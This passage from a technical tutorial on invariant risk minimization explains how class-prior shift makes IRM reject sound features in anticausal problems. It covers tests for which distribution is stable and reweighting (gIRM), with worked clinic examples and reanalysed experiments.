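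Researchers disagree about whether digit recognition is causal or anticausal. Schölkopf holds that the writer's intention causes the image. Kilbertus and colleagues, including Schölkopf, add that the label "7" covers all the brain states that intend a 7. In the dialogue that closes the IRM paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, one character argues that most supervised learning, including image classification, is causal because the model predicts how human annotators will label the image. If annotation is close to deterministic and works the same way everywhere, $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable. The other character concludes that this would explain why ERM does so well on such tasks.

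The two sides are arguing about different labels. Editing an image can change the label if the dataset records what an annotator later read in the image, but not if it records which digit the writer was asked to produce. The two labels agree for a clearly written digit, and a shift does little harm when the input nearly determines the label. The dispute matters more for a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence.

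*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) proposes a rule of thumb for language tasks. If someone produced the label from the text, or the text from the label, whichever came first is typically the cause. Summarization and grammatical tagging are causal by this rule. Inferring an author's characteristics, or the sentiment that led someone to write a review, is anticausal. Some tasks can be either. Predicting intent from text is anticausal if writers state their intent before writing, but causal if other people annotate the text later. In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, annotators saw a passage first and wrote questions to fit it, so finding the answer is anticausal. Natural Questions starts from search queries, which makes the same task causal. Researchers often combine such datasets without regard to direction, and step 1 then has no single answer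 for the pooled data.

### Step 2: count the classes in each environment

The labels in each environment should be counted before any resampling, because standardizing the class prior erases the evidence of label-prior shift. Wang and Veitch report that users of IRM routinely standardize it, often without documenting that they did.

Unequal label counts are compatible with label-prior shift but do not establish it. Suppose a risk factor causes an illness, and in every environment 80% of people with the factor and 10% of people without it are ill. Half the people in one environment have the factor, and a tenth in another. The share of ill people is $0.5\cdot0.8+0.5\cdot0.1=0.45$ in the first and $0.1\cdot0.8+0.9\cdot0.1=0.17$ in the second. If the risk factor were used as a diagnostic test, its sensitivity would be 0.89 in the first environment and 0.47 in the second. But $P(Y\mid X)$ is the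 same in both, so IRM would be right to keep the feature.

Unlabelled data are even less useful for telling which kind of shift has occurred. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that under label shift a change in $P(X)$ can be a powerful sign of a change in $P(Y)$, and uses this to get more out of a few labels. But this inference assumes label shift. In the two-clinic example, 55% of tests are positive at the first clinic and 27% at the second. If the test's error rates are the same at both clinics, 10% of the second clinic's patients are ill. If a test result implies the same probability of illness at both, $0.27\cdot0.818+0.73\cdot0.111$, or 30%, are ill. To tell which estimate is right, we need labels from the second clinic or knowledge of how the data arose.

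### Step 3: test which distribution is stable

Choose features that are believed to be sound, meaning that their link with the label is not spurious. Then fit one logistic regression to all the environments, with common slopes $b$ and a separate intercept $a_e$ for each environment:

$$\ln\frac{P_e(Y=1\mid x)}{P_e(Y=0\mid x)}=a_e+b^\top x.$$

Under label-prior shift, the difference between two environments' intercepts equals the difference between their prior log-odds, $\ln(\pi_e/(1-\pi_e))$. If only $P(X)$ has changed, the intercepts are equal. The table applies this to the two clinics and to the risk factor, listing the first environment's value first.

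| | Two clinics, one test | Risk factor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill people | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.17 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.89, 0.47 |
| Specificity | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.82, 0.98 |
| Chance of illness if positive | 0.82, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.80 |
| Chance of illness if negative | 0.11, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Slope | 3.58, 3.58 | 3.58, 3.58 |
| Gap in prior log-odds | 2.20 | 1.38 |
| Gap in intercepts | 2.20 | 0 |

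The slopes are identical, so only the intercepts can distinguish the two cases, given enough data. With 1,000 patients from each clinic, the standard error of the intercept gap is about 0.15, so a gap of 2.20 is clearly not zero. If 50% of patients were ill at one clinic and 45% at the other, the expected gap would be 0.20 with a standard error of 0.13, and the same number of patients would not be enough to distinguish the cases.

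A logistic regression with fixed slopes is too simple for many kinds of data. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, offer more general tests, which measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. The divergence between two joint distributions splits in two ways:

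$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{Y}+\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{X}+\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}.$$

For the two clinics, the total is 0.368. The class shares account for all of it, so $\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}$ is zero. $\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}$ is 0.207, which is also the extra log loss that the 10% clinic incurs by using the other clinic's predictor. For the risk factor, the total also happens to be 0.368, but $\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}$ is zero and $\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}$ is 0.192.

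Maia Polo and colleagues estimate the joint term and the two unconditional terms by training classifiers to predict which environment an example came from, and get the conditional terms by subtraction. To test whether $P(X\mid Y)$ is stable, they repeatedly shuffle the environment tags among examples of the same class and check whether the real divergence is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. To test $P(Y\mid X)$, they replace the labels in one environment with random draws from a fitted model of the label. The first test keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level when the label is discrete. The second does so only approximately, because its false alarms increase with the fitted model's error, so a low p-value may reflect a poor model rather than a real change. A high p-value from either test doesn't prove stability, because the test can miss a real shift when the sample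 is small. The estimated size of each change therefore matters as much as the p-values.

Noisy labels also make the kind of shift harder to identify. In a simulation in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), the true change in a numerical label given the features is 1.0. The estimate stays close to 1.0 when the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the change becomes harder to identify when that standard deviation is far above 1. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) proposes a test that analysts can check as data arrive, without fixing the sample size in advance. It tests for one label shift, specified beforehand, so it is more useful for confirming a diagnosis than for making one.

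Published accuracy figures can serve as a rougher check. Van Amsterdam (2024) shows in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that label-prior shift worsens calibration but leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one.) When only $P(X)$ changes, a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC usually changes. If both calibration and AUC are stable, the environments probably do not differ enough to show which kind of shift is present.

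Van Amsterdam compared this with 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models. The change in AUC between the original study and the validation study varied about eight times as much for models that predict future illness, a mostly causal task, as for models that diagnose present illness. This is the expected direction, but only 16 of the studies concerned diagnosis, and the data didn't include calibration.

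The following table gives the readings for features believed to be sound.

| Result | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| $P(X\mid Y)$ is stable, and the intercept gap equals the gap in prior log-odds | Label-prior shift: the IRM condition will reject sound features |
| $P(Y\mid X)$ is stable, and the intercepts are equal although class shares differ | A shift in $P(X)$ only: the IRM condition fits, and rebalancing the classes would do damage |
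| Slopes are equal, but the intercept gap matches neither prediction | Probably both shifts at once |
| Slopes differ | A spurious feature among those chosen, noisy labels, or a real change in the mechanism |
| $P(X)$ is stable, but $P(Y\mid X)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ both change | Something outside the features affects the label differently in each environment |
| Class shares and both conditional distributions are stable | The environments cannot reveal the direction |

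The case in the third row may be common. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics consider pure label shift and pure covariate shift insufficient for many tasks, and studies the kind of shift that arises when one follows the other. Suppose the 10% clinic starts receiving referrals chosen by test result, so that half of its patients now test positive. A positive result still means a 33% chance of illness, and the intercept gap to the 50% clinic remains 2.20. But the share of ill patients rises to 17%, so the gap in prior log-odds falls to 1.56.

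Noisy labels can disguise a label-prior shift. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes medical images and their labels as two effects of an underlying condition, which allows the label to be wrong. Suppose the test in the two-clinic example detects the true disease equally well at both clinics, but 10% of recorded diagnoses are wrong. At the 50% clinic, 90% of the patients recorded as ill really are ill, and the test's apparent sensitivity is 0.83. At the 10% clinic, healthy patients are so common that false diagnoses of illness are as numerous as correct ones. Only half of the patients recorded as ill really are, and apparent sensitivity falls to 0.55. When $Y$ is the recorded label, $P(X\mid Y)$, $P(Y\mid X)$ and the slopes all differ between the clinics.

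Wang and Veitch's example for the fifth row is predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people may write upbeat reviews and also rate reviews generously, and the number of such people may differ between books and electronics. There may therefore be no single predictor that works for both product types, even after training has removed every spurious feature.

### Why the test fails on raw inputs

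All these readings assume that the chosen features are sound. Raw images or text mix sound and spurious features, and the mixture can produce almost any result. Suppose some patients' files in the two-clinic example carry a mark that agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time at the 50% clinic and 90% at the 10% clinic, and that is independent of the test within each class. The difference between the clinics' log-odds is then 1.39 for patients with the mark and 3.01 for patients without it. An analyst would conclude that neither distribution is stable, although with the test alone the difference is the expected 2.20 whether the result is positive or negative.

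A mark that identifies the clinic, like the camera stamp described earlier, is worse because the regression cannot separate the stamp's effect from the clinic's intercept. If the analyst leaves out the separate intercepts, the stamp accounts for the differences between clinics and $P(Y\mid X)$ looks perfectly stable, so the analyst will mistake a clear label-prior shift for a causal problem.

The test is therefore best run on a few measurements, such as a laboratory result or an expert's grading of blood-vessel damage, whose link with the label someone can defend on other grounds. It cannot show which features are sound. If it gives different results for different features, some may be causes of the label and others effects. Van Amsterdam notes that many diagnostic models include risk factors such as age alongside symptoms.

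### Equal class shares hide the direction

When every environment has the same class shares, the data may fit both causal directions equally well. Colored MNIST reduced to two bits shows this. Let $S$ be 1 if the digit is 5–9 and let $C$ be 1 if the image is red. The original procedure flips $S$ with probability 0.25 to get the label $Y$, then flips $Y$ with probability $p_e$ to get $C$. Now reverse the first step, so that $Y$ comes first and flipping it with probability 0.25 gives $S$. If the starting bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, both procedures produce

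$$P_e(s,y,c)=\tfrac12\;q(s,y)\;r_e(c,y),$$

where $q$ is 0.75 if $s=y$ and 0.25 otherwise, and $r_e$ is $1-p_e$ if $c=y$ and $p_e$ otherwise. The joint distributions are identical, so no test could tell them apart, however large the sample. Wang and Veitch can thus call Colored MNIST anticausal although the code that generates it makes the digit a cause of the label.

Both the IRM condition and class-conditional matching select the digit here, as the earlier comparison of the three conditions showed. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that class-conditional matching could in principle solve their task equally well, but say it would fail if the distribution of the digits changed.

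An environment with different class shares would distinguish between the two accounts. Suppose 30% of its images have label 1. An image of 5–9 then has label 1 with probability 0.75 if the digit causes the label, as before, but only 0.56 if the label causes the digit. Success on a benchmark with constant class shares is therefore no evidence about which method to use when the shares vary.

### Step 4: check whether the environments created the shift

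Sometimes the class shares differ because of how someone divided the data. If a hospital moves confirmed cases to a separate ward and then treats each ward as an environment, it builds a label-prior shift into its dataset. Methods that infer environments from unlabelled groups can introduce the same kind of shift.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that split the training data into groups using the spurious features, sometimes with the label, and then apply IRM or a similar method to the groups. It identifies two necessary criteria. *Falsity exposure* requires every spurious cue that predicts the label to do so differently in different groups, since otherwise the groups give no evidence that the cue is unstable. *Label balance* requires the ratio between any two classes to be the same in every group.

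Their theorem on label balance concerns predictors whose output is independent of the spurious features within each class. If the groups depend only on the spurious features and the label, the output distribution of such a predictor within each class is the same in every group. This is class-conditional matching with groups in place of environments. By the argument of the previous section, when label balance fails and the class ratios differ between groups, such a predictor can satisfy the IRM-type constraint only if it separates the classes perfectly.

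They assume that the sound features are independent of the spurious ones within each class. Dividing the data by spurious features and label can therefore change the class shares, but it doesn't change the distribution of the sound features within each class. As a result, step 3 will find label-prior shift across these groups even if the original problem is causal.

Several methods violate the criteria. Chen and colleagues find that clustering examples by their spurious features guarantees neither criterion, and that clustering them by how the spurious features predict the label does not ensure label balance. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* proposed EIIL, a widely used method that in effect separates examples where a spurious cue gives the right answer from those where it gives the wrong one. On Colored MNIST these two groups satisfy both criteria, because the classes are equally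 common and colour is equally reliable for each. On MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the ratio of the first class to the second was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other. The log-odds differ by 2.83, which is more than the difference between the two clinics.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common, and a cue occurs in 80% of class 1 and 40% of class 0. The cue is right when it is present in class 1 (40% of all examples) or absent in class 0 (30%). Class 1 therefore makes up 57% of the examples where the cue is right, but only 33% of those where it is wrong.

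To measure the effect of imbalance, Chen and colleagues added a second spurious cue to Colored MNIST, a black patch in one of two corners. In training, colour agreed with the label 90% of the time and the patch 70%, but neither predicted the label in the test set. They built groups from the true spurious features, weighted the examples to balance the labels, and trained with the IRMv1 penalty. Test accuracy was 70.2%, against 54.5% for ERM and a ceiling of about 75%. Accuracy fell to 65.4% when they deliberately understated the share of class 0 in the weights by a factor of 1.2, and to 59.4% with a factor of 2. They chose the settings for all these results using data from the test distribution. The weights also enter the ordinary loss, where they help weaken the link between the cues and the label, so the penalty may not account for the whole drop.

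Falsity exposure mattered in the same experiment. Splitting the data by whether the stronger cue, colour, gave the correct label produced groups with balanced labels. But the patch predicted the label equally well in both groups, so the split did not reveal that the patch was a spurious cue, and accuracy was 63.9%.

The differences were smaller on real text. Chen and colleagues trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which word overlap no longer predicts the label. ERM scored 64.9%, IRMv1 with EIIL's groups 66.4%, and IRMv1 with the balanced groups Chen and colleagues built 68.7%, with standard deviations of one to three points. Balancing the labels within EIIL's groups, without changing the groups, gave 63.9%, so correcting the class shares did not help when the groups still failed to expose the spurious cues.

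## Rebalancing the classes before applying IRM

If a difference in class priors makes IRM reject sound features, the smallest fix is to equalize the priors first. Chen and colleagues did this for their groups by weighting examples to balance the labels. Wang and Veitch develop the idea into a general method for anticausal problems, *generalized IRM* (gIRM), and prove that it accepts the representations IRM wrongly rejects. The same weighting is harmful in causal problems, so using gIRM requires knowing whether a problem is causal or anticausal.

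### Why the weighted condition accepts sound features

Choose a reference class prior $P_0(Y)$, for instance half and half. In environment $e$, give every example with label $y$ the weight $P_0(y)/P_e(y)$, then impose the IRM condition on the weighted losses:

$$w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}\;\mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\frac{P_0(Y)}{P_e(Y)}\,L\big(Y,\bar w(\Phi(X))\big)\right]\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

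Here $L$ is the loss on a single example. Every class in the reference prior has to occur in every environment, since otherwise computing the weight would require dividing by zero.

In the two-clinic example with an even reference prior, every patient at the 50% clinic has weight 1. At the 10% clinic, an ill patient has weight 0.5/0.1, or 5, and a healthy one has weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Of 1,000 patients there, the 90 ill ones who test positive now count as 450, and the 180 healthy ones who test positive count as 100. The weighted chance of illness after a positive test is 450/550, or 0.818, the same as at the 50% clinic, and one classifier is optimal at both.

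The general proof takes two steps. Suppose $\Phi(X)$ has the same distribution within each class in every environment. Split the weighted loss by class:

$$\sum_y P_e(y)\,\frac{P_0(y)}{P_e(y)}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[L(y,\bar w(\Phi(X)))\mid Y=y\big]=\sum_y P_0(y)\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(y,\bar w(\Phi(X)))\mid Y=y\big].$$

The class prior $P_e(y)$ cancels. The remaining average depends only on how $\Phi(X)$ is distributed within class $y$, so it doesn't depend on $e$ either. Each classifier $\bar w$ therefore has the same weighted loss in every environment, and the environments share the same best classifier. This works for any loss, any number of classes and any reference prior that meets the requirement above.

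The converse does not hold, so Wang and Veitch describe gIRM as a further relaxation of class-conditional matching. With two classes and log loss, gIRM only requires the likelihood ratio at each value of $\Phi(X)$ to be the same everywhere. Suppose the test in the two-clinic example can also be inconclusive, and is for 20% of patients at one clinic and 5% at the other, whether or not they are ill. An inconclusive result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ratios for positive and negative results stay at 4.5 and 0.125. Class-conditional matching would reject the test because its results are distributed differently at the two clinics. gIRM would keep it, which seems right, since each result is equally good evidence at both.

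Rebalancing also removes the benefit of using the camera stamp, since the clinics then have the same weighted share of ill patients. This is a reason to apply the weights to the ordinary loss as well as the IRMv1 penalty, because if only the penalty is weighted, using the stamp still lowers the ordinary loss. Wang and Veitch mention both implementations and found no difference between them in their two experiments, but neither experiment has a feature that identifies the environment.

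### What the weights cost, and an alternative

Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i r_i)^2/\sum_i r_i^2$ for weights $r_i$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. At the 10% clinic it is $1/(0.1\cdot 5^2+0.9\cdot 0.56^2)$, or about 36%, of the real sample size. If 1% of patients were ill, it would be about 4%.

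*Subsetting* discards examples of the common class instead of using weights, which would leave 200 of the clinic's 1,000 patients. *Upsampling* draws the rare class more often. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that upsampling is equivalent in expectation to weighting the loss, so it recovers no lost information.

Choosing a reference prior between those of the environments spreads the loss of effective sample size across them. With 30% ill as the reference, the effective sample size is 86% of the actual size at the first clinic and 69% at the second, compared with 100% and 36% when the first clinic's own prior is the reference.

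An offset achieves much the same without weights. Let the model's log-odds in environment $e$ be

$$f(x)+\ln\frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e},$$

where the second term is a known constant, 0 at the 50% clinic and −2.197 at the 10% clinic. The model learns only $f$, and the IRM condition becomes a requirement that one $f$ be optimal everywhere once each environment's constant is added. In the two-clinic example $f$ is the log likelihood ratio, 1.504 for a positive test and −2.079 for a negative one. Weighting to an even prior gives the same values, so with unlimited data the choice makes no difference.

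With limited data, the offset gives somewhat more precise estimates than the weights. For 1,000 patients per clinic and known class shares, the standard error of $f$ after a negative test is 0.18 with weights and 0.14 with the offset. After a positive test, it is about 0.08 with either. The weights do worse after a negative test because only ten ill patients at the 10% clinic test negative, and each of them counts five times.

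The two methods also differ when the model is too simple to represent the true likelihood ratio. Weighting gives the best fit under the reference prior, while the offset gives the best fit under the observed priors. Neither $f$ nor the weighted classifier gives correct probabilities at a clinic with some other share of ill patients until someone adds that clinic's prior.

### The two-bit experiment

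Wang and Veitch test gIRM on a two-bit version of Colored MNIST introduced by Kamath and colleagues. The label $Y$ is +1 or −1, the stable feature $X_1$ stands for the digit, and the spurious feature $X_2$ stands for the colour. The label comes first, and each feature copies it with some chance of error, so the problem is anticausal. There are four training environments. The last row of the table follows from the others by Bayes' rule.

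| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training 3 | Training 4 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=-1$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ agrees with $Y$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $X_2$ agrees with $Y$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| $P(Y=+1\mid X_1=+1)$ | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The next table shows the log-odds that IRMv1 and its weighted version, gIRMv1, learned with log loss. The ERM column is calculated from the set-up, with the four environments pooled in equal numbers.

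| Input | ERM | IRMv1 | gIRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=+1,\;X_2=+1$ | 3.12 | 2.53 | 1.16 |
| $X_1=+1,\;X_2=-1$ | −0.78 | −0.93 | 1.08 |
| $X_1=-1,\;X_2=+1$ | 0.92 | −0.08 | −1.11 |
| $X_1=-1,\;X_2=-1$ | −2.98 | −3.19 | −1.03 |

gIRMv1 almost ignores $X_2$. Its outputs are close to ±1.10, the log-odds of 75%, and it classifies 75% of the test environment correctly, the best possible without using the reversed feature.

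The IRMv1 predictor predicts +1 only when both bits are +1. In the test environment, it correctly classifies 7.5% of the examples with label +1 and 77.5% of those with label −1, for an accuracy of 42.5%, which is worse than guessing. This accuracy depends on the single output of −0.08. If that output had been slightly above zero, the predictor would have followed $X_2$ in every case and scored 10%, like ERM. Wang and Veitch report similar results with squared loss.

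They also chose the reliability of $X_1$ to avoid the cases where Kamath and colleagues had shown that IRMv1 fails even with constant class priors. gIRMv1 would fail in those cases too. When the classes are already balanced in every environment, all of gIRMv1's weights are 1, so it is identical to IRMv1.

### The penalty does not reject the stable feature

Because the class prior shifts, the full IRM condition rejects $X_1$ and every other representation of these two bits. But a check that the paper omits shows that the IRMv1 penalty does not reject $X_1$, so such a rejection does not explain this result.

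Take the predictor $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$, which gives label +1 a probability of 75% when $X_1=+1$ and 25% otherwise. Among examples with label +1, three quarters have output 1.10 and error −0.25, and one quarter have output −1.10 and error −0.75, so their average gradient is

$$0.75\,(-0.25)(1.10)+0.25\,(-0.75)(-1.10)=0.$$

The same cancellation occurs among examples with label −1, so the penalty is zero at every class prior, and therefore in all four environments. This also happened for one predictor in the two-clinic example. But when the predictor outputs 75%, the true probability ranges from 0.25 to 0.96 across the four environments and is not 0.75 in any of them.

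The blind spot comes from symmetry, since $X_1$ is wrong equally often in both classes. The cancellation also occurs for a graded feature whose distribution in one class is the mirror image of its distribution in the other. Here it happens to help, because the test environment is balanced and the predictor's probabilities are exactly right there.

IRMv1 went wrong in this run by keeping $X_2$, which could simply be due to a low penalty weight. Summed over the four environments, the log loss is 1.35 for the printed IRMv1 outputs and 2.25 for $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$. The squared gradients sum to 0.030 for the printed outputs and zero for $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$. The printed outputs therefore have the lower objective only while the weight $\lambda$ is below about $0.90/0.030$, or 30. Wang and Veitch do not report the weight they used. If it was above that threshold, training did not reach the objective's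 global minimum. This is possible because the IRMv1 objective can have local minima, as Kamath and colleagues point out.

Alternatively, the run may have differed from its description, perhaps by using only two environments. The printed outputs fit a slightly different set-up suspiciously well. If 90% and 10% of examples in the first two environments have label +1, instead of label −1, the gradients there are 0.0001 and −0.0003, which are zero to within rounding. The gradients in the other two environments are clearly nonzero, whichever label has the stated shares.

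That would change the advice about $\lambda$. A predictor on two bits has four outputs, and two environments impose only two equations on them, so many predictors that use $X_2$ have zero penalty and a larger $\lambda$ cannot exclude them. In those two environments, the printed outputs have a summed loss of 0.72, against 1.12 for $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$. With all four environments as described, only four predictors have exactly zero penalty: the constant zero, $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$, and two that use $X_1$ for one value of $X_2$ and output zero for the other. Of these, $(\ln 3)\cdot X_1$ has the lowest loss, so a very large $\lambda$ would select it without rebalancing.

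In either case, the experiment is better evidence for gIRM than against IRMv1. A fair comparison would report both methods over a range of weights.

Raising the weight too far makes IRM sensitive to sampling noise. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which $X_1$ agrees with the label exactly 75% of the time, then imitated sampling noise by changing the rates to 74.5%, 75.5% and 74.9%, with similar small changes for $X_2$. The version of IRM that requires a gradient of exactly zero switched from the right predictor to one that always outputs zero. A fixed, moderate weight tolerates such noise better, but they know of no principled way to choose it. The problem is likely to be worse after rebalancing. With 100 ill patients at the 10% clinic, the standard error of the test's sensitivity is three percentage points, six times the largest change they made to $X_1$.

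### Rebalancing a causal problem

Wang and Veitch ran a second experiment with the first step reversed. $X_1$ is generated first, with the shares that $Y$ had in the first experiment, and $Y$ copies it with an error rate of 25%. $X_2$ still copies $Y$. The features agree with the label as often as in the first experiment, and the class shares still differ between environments, but by less.

The results are the opposite. IRMv1 outputs 1.1 when $X_1=+1$ and −1.1 when $X_1=-1$, whatever $X_2$ is, which is the correct answer. gIRMv1 outputs zero for every input. The weights have destroyed the stable relation, as a direct calculation with an even reference prior confirms:

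| | Training 1 | Training 2 | Training 3 | Training 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with $Y=-1$ before weighting | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $X_1$ agrees with $Y$, before | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $X_1$ agrees with $Y$, after | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| $P(Y=+1\mid X_1=+1)$, before | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| $P(Y=+1\mid X_1=+1)$, after | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

In the first environment, only 10% of examples have $X_1=+1$. Most examples with label +1 are therefore cases in which $Y$ miscopied $X_1=-1$. These errors make up 22.5% of the environment, while correct copies with label +1 make up 7.5%. Giving label +1 more weight upweights the errors along with the correct copies, which weakens the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$. The amount of weakening depends on how common $X_1=+1$ is, so a relation that was the same in every environment now varies between them.

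Rebalancing also makes the risk factor from the previous section predict illness differently in each environment. For people with the risk factor, the chance of illness goes from 80% in both environments to 83% in one and 95% in the other. For people without it, the chance goes from 10% in both to 12% in the first and 35% in the second.

In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with neural networks. They balanced the label and a known spurious factor jointly to make them independent, a stronger step than balancing the classes. In an anticausal task on handwritten digits, this raised accuracy on data without the spurious association from 72% to 88%. In a causal task, predicting whether readers would find an Amazon review helpful, accuracy rose only from 56% with class-balanced training to 58% with joint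 balancing.

In the review task, Schrouff and colleagues also added a penalty that pushes the predictions to be independent of the spurious factor. At similar penalty strengths, models trained on the balanced data were less accurate than models trained on the original data. Balancing had made the non-spurious part of the text statistically dependent on the spurious factor, so the penalty removed useful information as well. They conclude that balancing should not be a default step.

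### What this means for class-balanced sampling

Many training pipelines already balance the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes class-balancing as a surprisingly powerful way to improve accuracy on the worst-performing group without group labels, though it finds that weighting has mixed effects. Balancing determines which errors matter most under ERM, and under IRM it also determines which relation has to be stable. Wang and Veitch stress that it amounts to a change in the assumed causal structure. Since users of IRM often do not document this step, a published score for "IRM" may be a score for gIRM. Anyone comparing two such scores needs to know the class proportions used to compute the penalty.

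Whether the classes are balanced within each environment or across the pooled data matters as much. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) uses a common version of balancing as a baseline, in which each mini-batch (the few examples used in one training step) has equal numbers of each class on average. If the batches come from the pooled data, this does not solve the problem for IRM. In the two-clinic example, 30% of the pooled patients are ill, so pooled balancing gives ill patients a weight of 1.67 and healthy ones 0.71 at both clinics. The share of ill patients becomes 70% at the first clinic and 21% at the second. The log-odds still differ by $\ln 9$, as before, so gIRM needs separate weights for each environment.

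Pooled balancing therefore also avoids the kind of damage seen in the mirror experiment. Using the same weights in every environment shifts the log-odds of $P(Y\mid X)$ by the same constant in each, so a stable relation stays stable and only the probabilities need correcting afterwards.

### Weights can fade in large networks

The theorem is about expected losses, and weights can have almost no effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence deep networks early in training, but less as training continues if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Once the network fits every label, it can lower all the losses together by making its outputs more extreme, whatever the weights. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, and batch normalization restored some of the effect,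 but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of this.

In a more recent re-test, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with imbalanced classes and found that a class-weighted loss made no visible difference to the predictions. L2 regularization restored the effect of the weights in a two-class task but not in the imbalanced one.

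In gIRM, the penalty also fades. When the network fits every training label with high confidence, the prediction errors shrink much faster than the outputs grow, so the penalty's gradient approaches zero in every environment, with or without weights. A spurious feature that helped the network memorize the labels then goes unpenalized. The offset doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to the log-odds of a confidently correct output multiplies the remaining loss by a constant, just as a weight would.

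Subsetting has an advantage here because it changes which examples the network trains on. *Simple data balancing* compared the two approaches on a toy problem, balancing groups defined by both label and spurious feature. Subsetting produced a model that relied on the sound feature, while reweighting did so only if training stopped at the right moment. Another option is to train a small classifier on top of a fixed encoder, provided the classifier cannot fit every label.

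### IRM on text with balanced classes

The best evidence on real text comes from such a set-up, in the experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues described earlier. Their one anticausal task was to classify IMDB film descriptions as thrillers or romances. The table shows accuracy for each kind of spurious feature.

| How the spurious feature arose | ERM, training-like data | IRM, training-like data | ERM, feature reversed | IRM, feature reversed |
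|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word inserted according to the label | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.728 |
| A hidden common cause of the label and an inserted word | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| Selection by length of description | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.209 | 0.701 |

The data in the third row contain no artificial words. Long romances and short thrillers made up 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, while the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers. ERM had learned to use length and was wrong on about four out of five test examples.

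IRM evidently does not fail just because a problem is anticausal, but Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that their design excludes label shift. With constant, balanced classes, every gIRM weight is 1, so the results support gIRM as much as IRM. They cannot show how either method performs when the share of thrillers changes.

The same experiments show how much the results depend on the penalty weight. Grunenwald and colleagues chose 100 after comparing four values by accuracy on data with the feature reversed. Someone facing a new environment would not have such data. For biographies in which gender was the spurious feature, they used a weight of 1,000, again with balanced classes, and average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. For film reviews with actors' names inserted as misleading cues, a weight of 10 gave 74.5% accuracy, slightly above ERM's 73.9%, but a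 weight of 100 lowered it to 70.4%.

gIRM itself has had a much narrower test, since Wang and Veitch tried it only on the two-bit data. The nearest result on images is that of Chen and colleagues, whose accuracy on a modified Colored MNIST fell when the balancing weights misstated the class shares. The film descriptions would allow a more direct test: make thrillers 80% of one environment and 20% of the other, and train IRMv1 with and without the weights.

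## Matching features within each class

In an anticausal problem, training can enforce class-conditional matching, $\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y$, instead of rebalancing, which equalizes the class priors before fitting one best classifier. Matching requires the features within each class to have the same distribution in every environment, a condition that gIRM relaxes. The diagnostic test in the two-clinic example meets this condition without weights because its error rates are the same at both clinics.

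### A hidden cause that varies between environments

Wang and Veitch derive the condition from a model of how environments come to differ. Let $Z$ stand for the spurious factors, such as the lighting in the room where a nurse photographs a retina. $Z$ affects the features but not the label. An unobserved variable $U$ affects both $Z$ and $Y$, which makes them correlated. Environments differ only in the distribution of $U$:

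$$P_e(X,Y)=\int P_0(X,Y\mid U=u)\,P_e(u)\,du,$$

where $P_0$ is the same everywhere.

In the two-clinic example, $U$ could be age. Suppose 60% of older patients and 5% of younger ones are ill, nurses leave the room light on for 90% of older patients and 20% of younger ones, and the test responds only to the disease. If 82% of patients at one clinic and 9% at the other are older, then 50% of patients at the first and 10% at the second are ill, as before.

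| | 50% clinic | 10% clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Positive test, ill patients | 90% | 90% |
| Positive test, healthy patients | 20% | 20% |
| Bright photograph, ill patients | 89% | 58% |
| Bright photograph, healthy patients | 66% | 23% |

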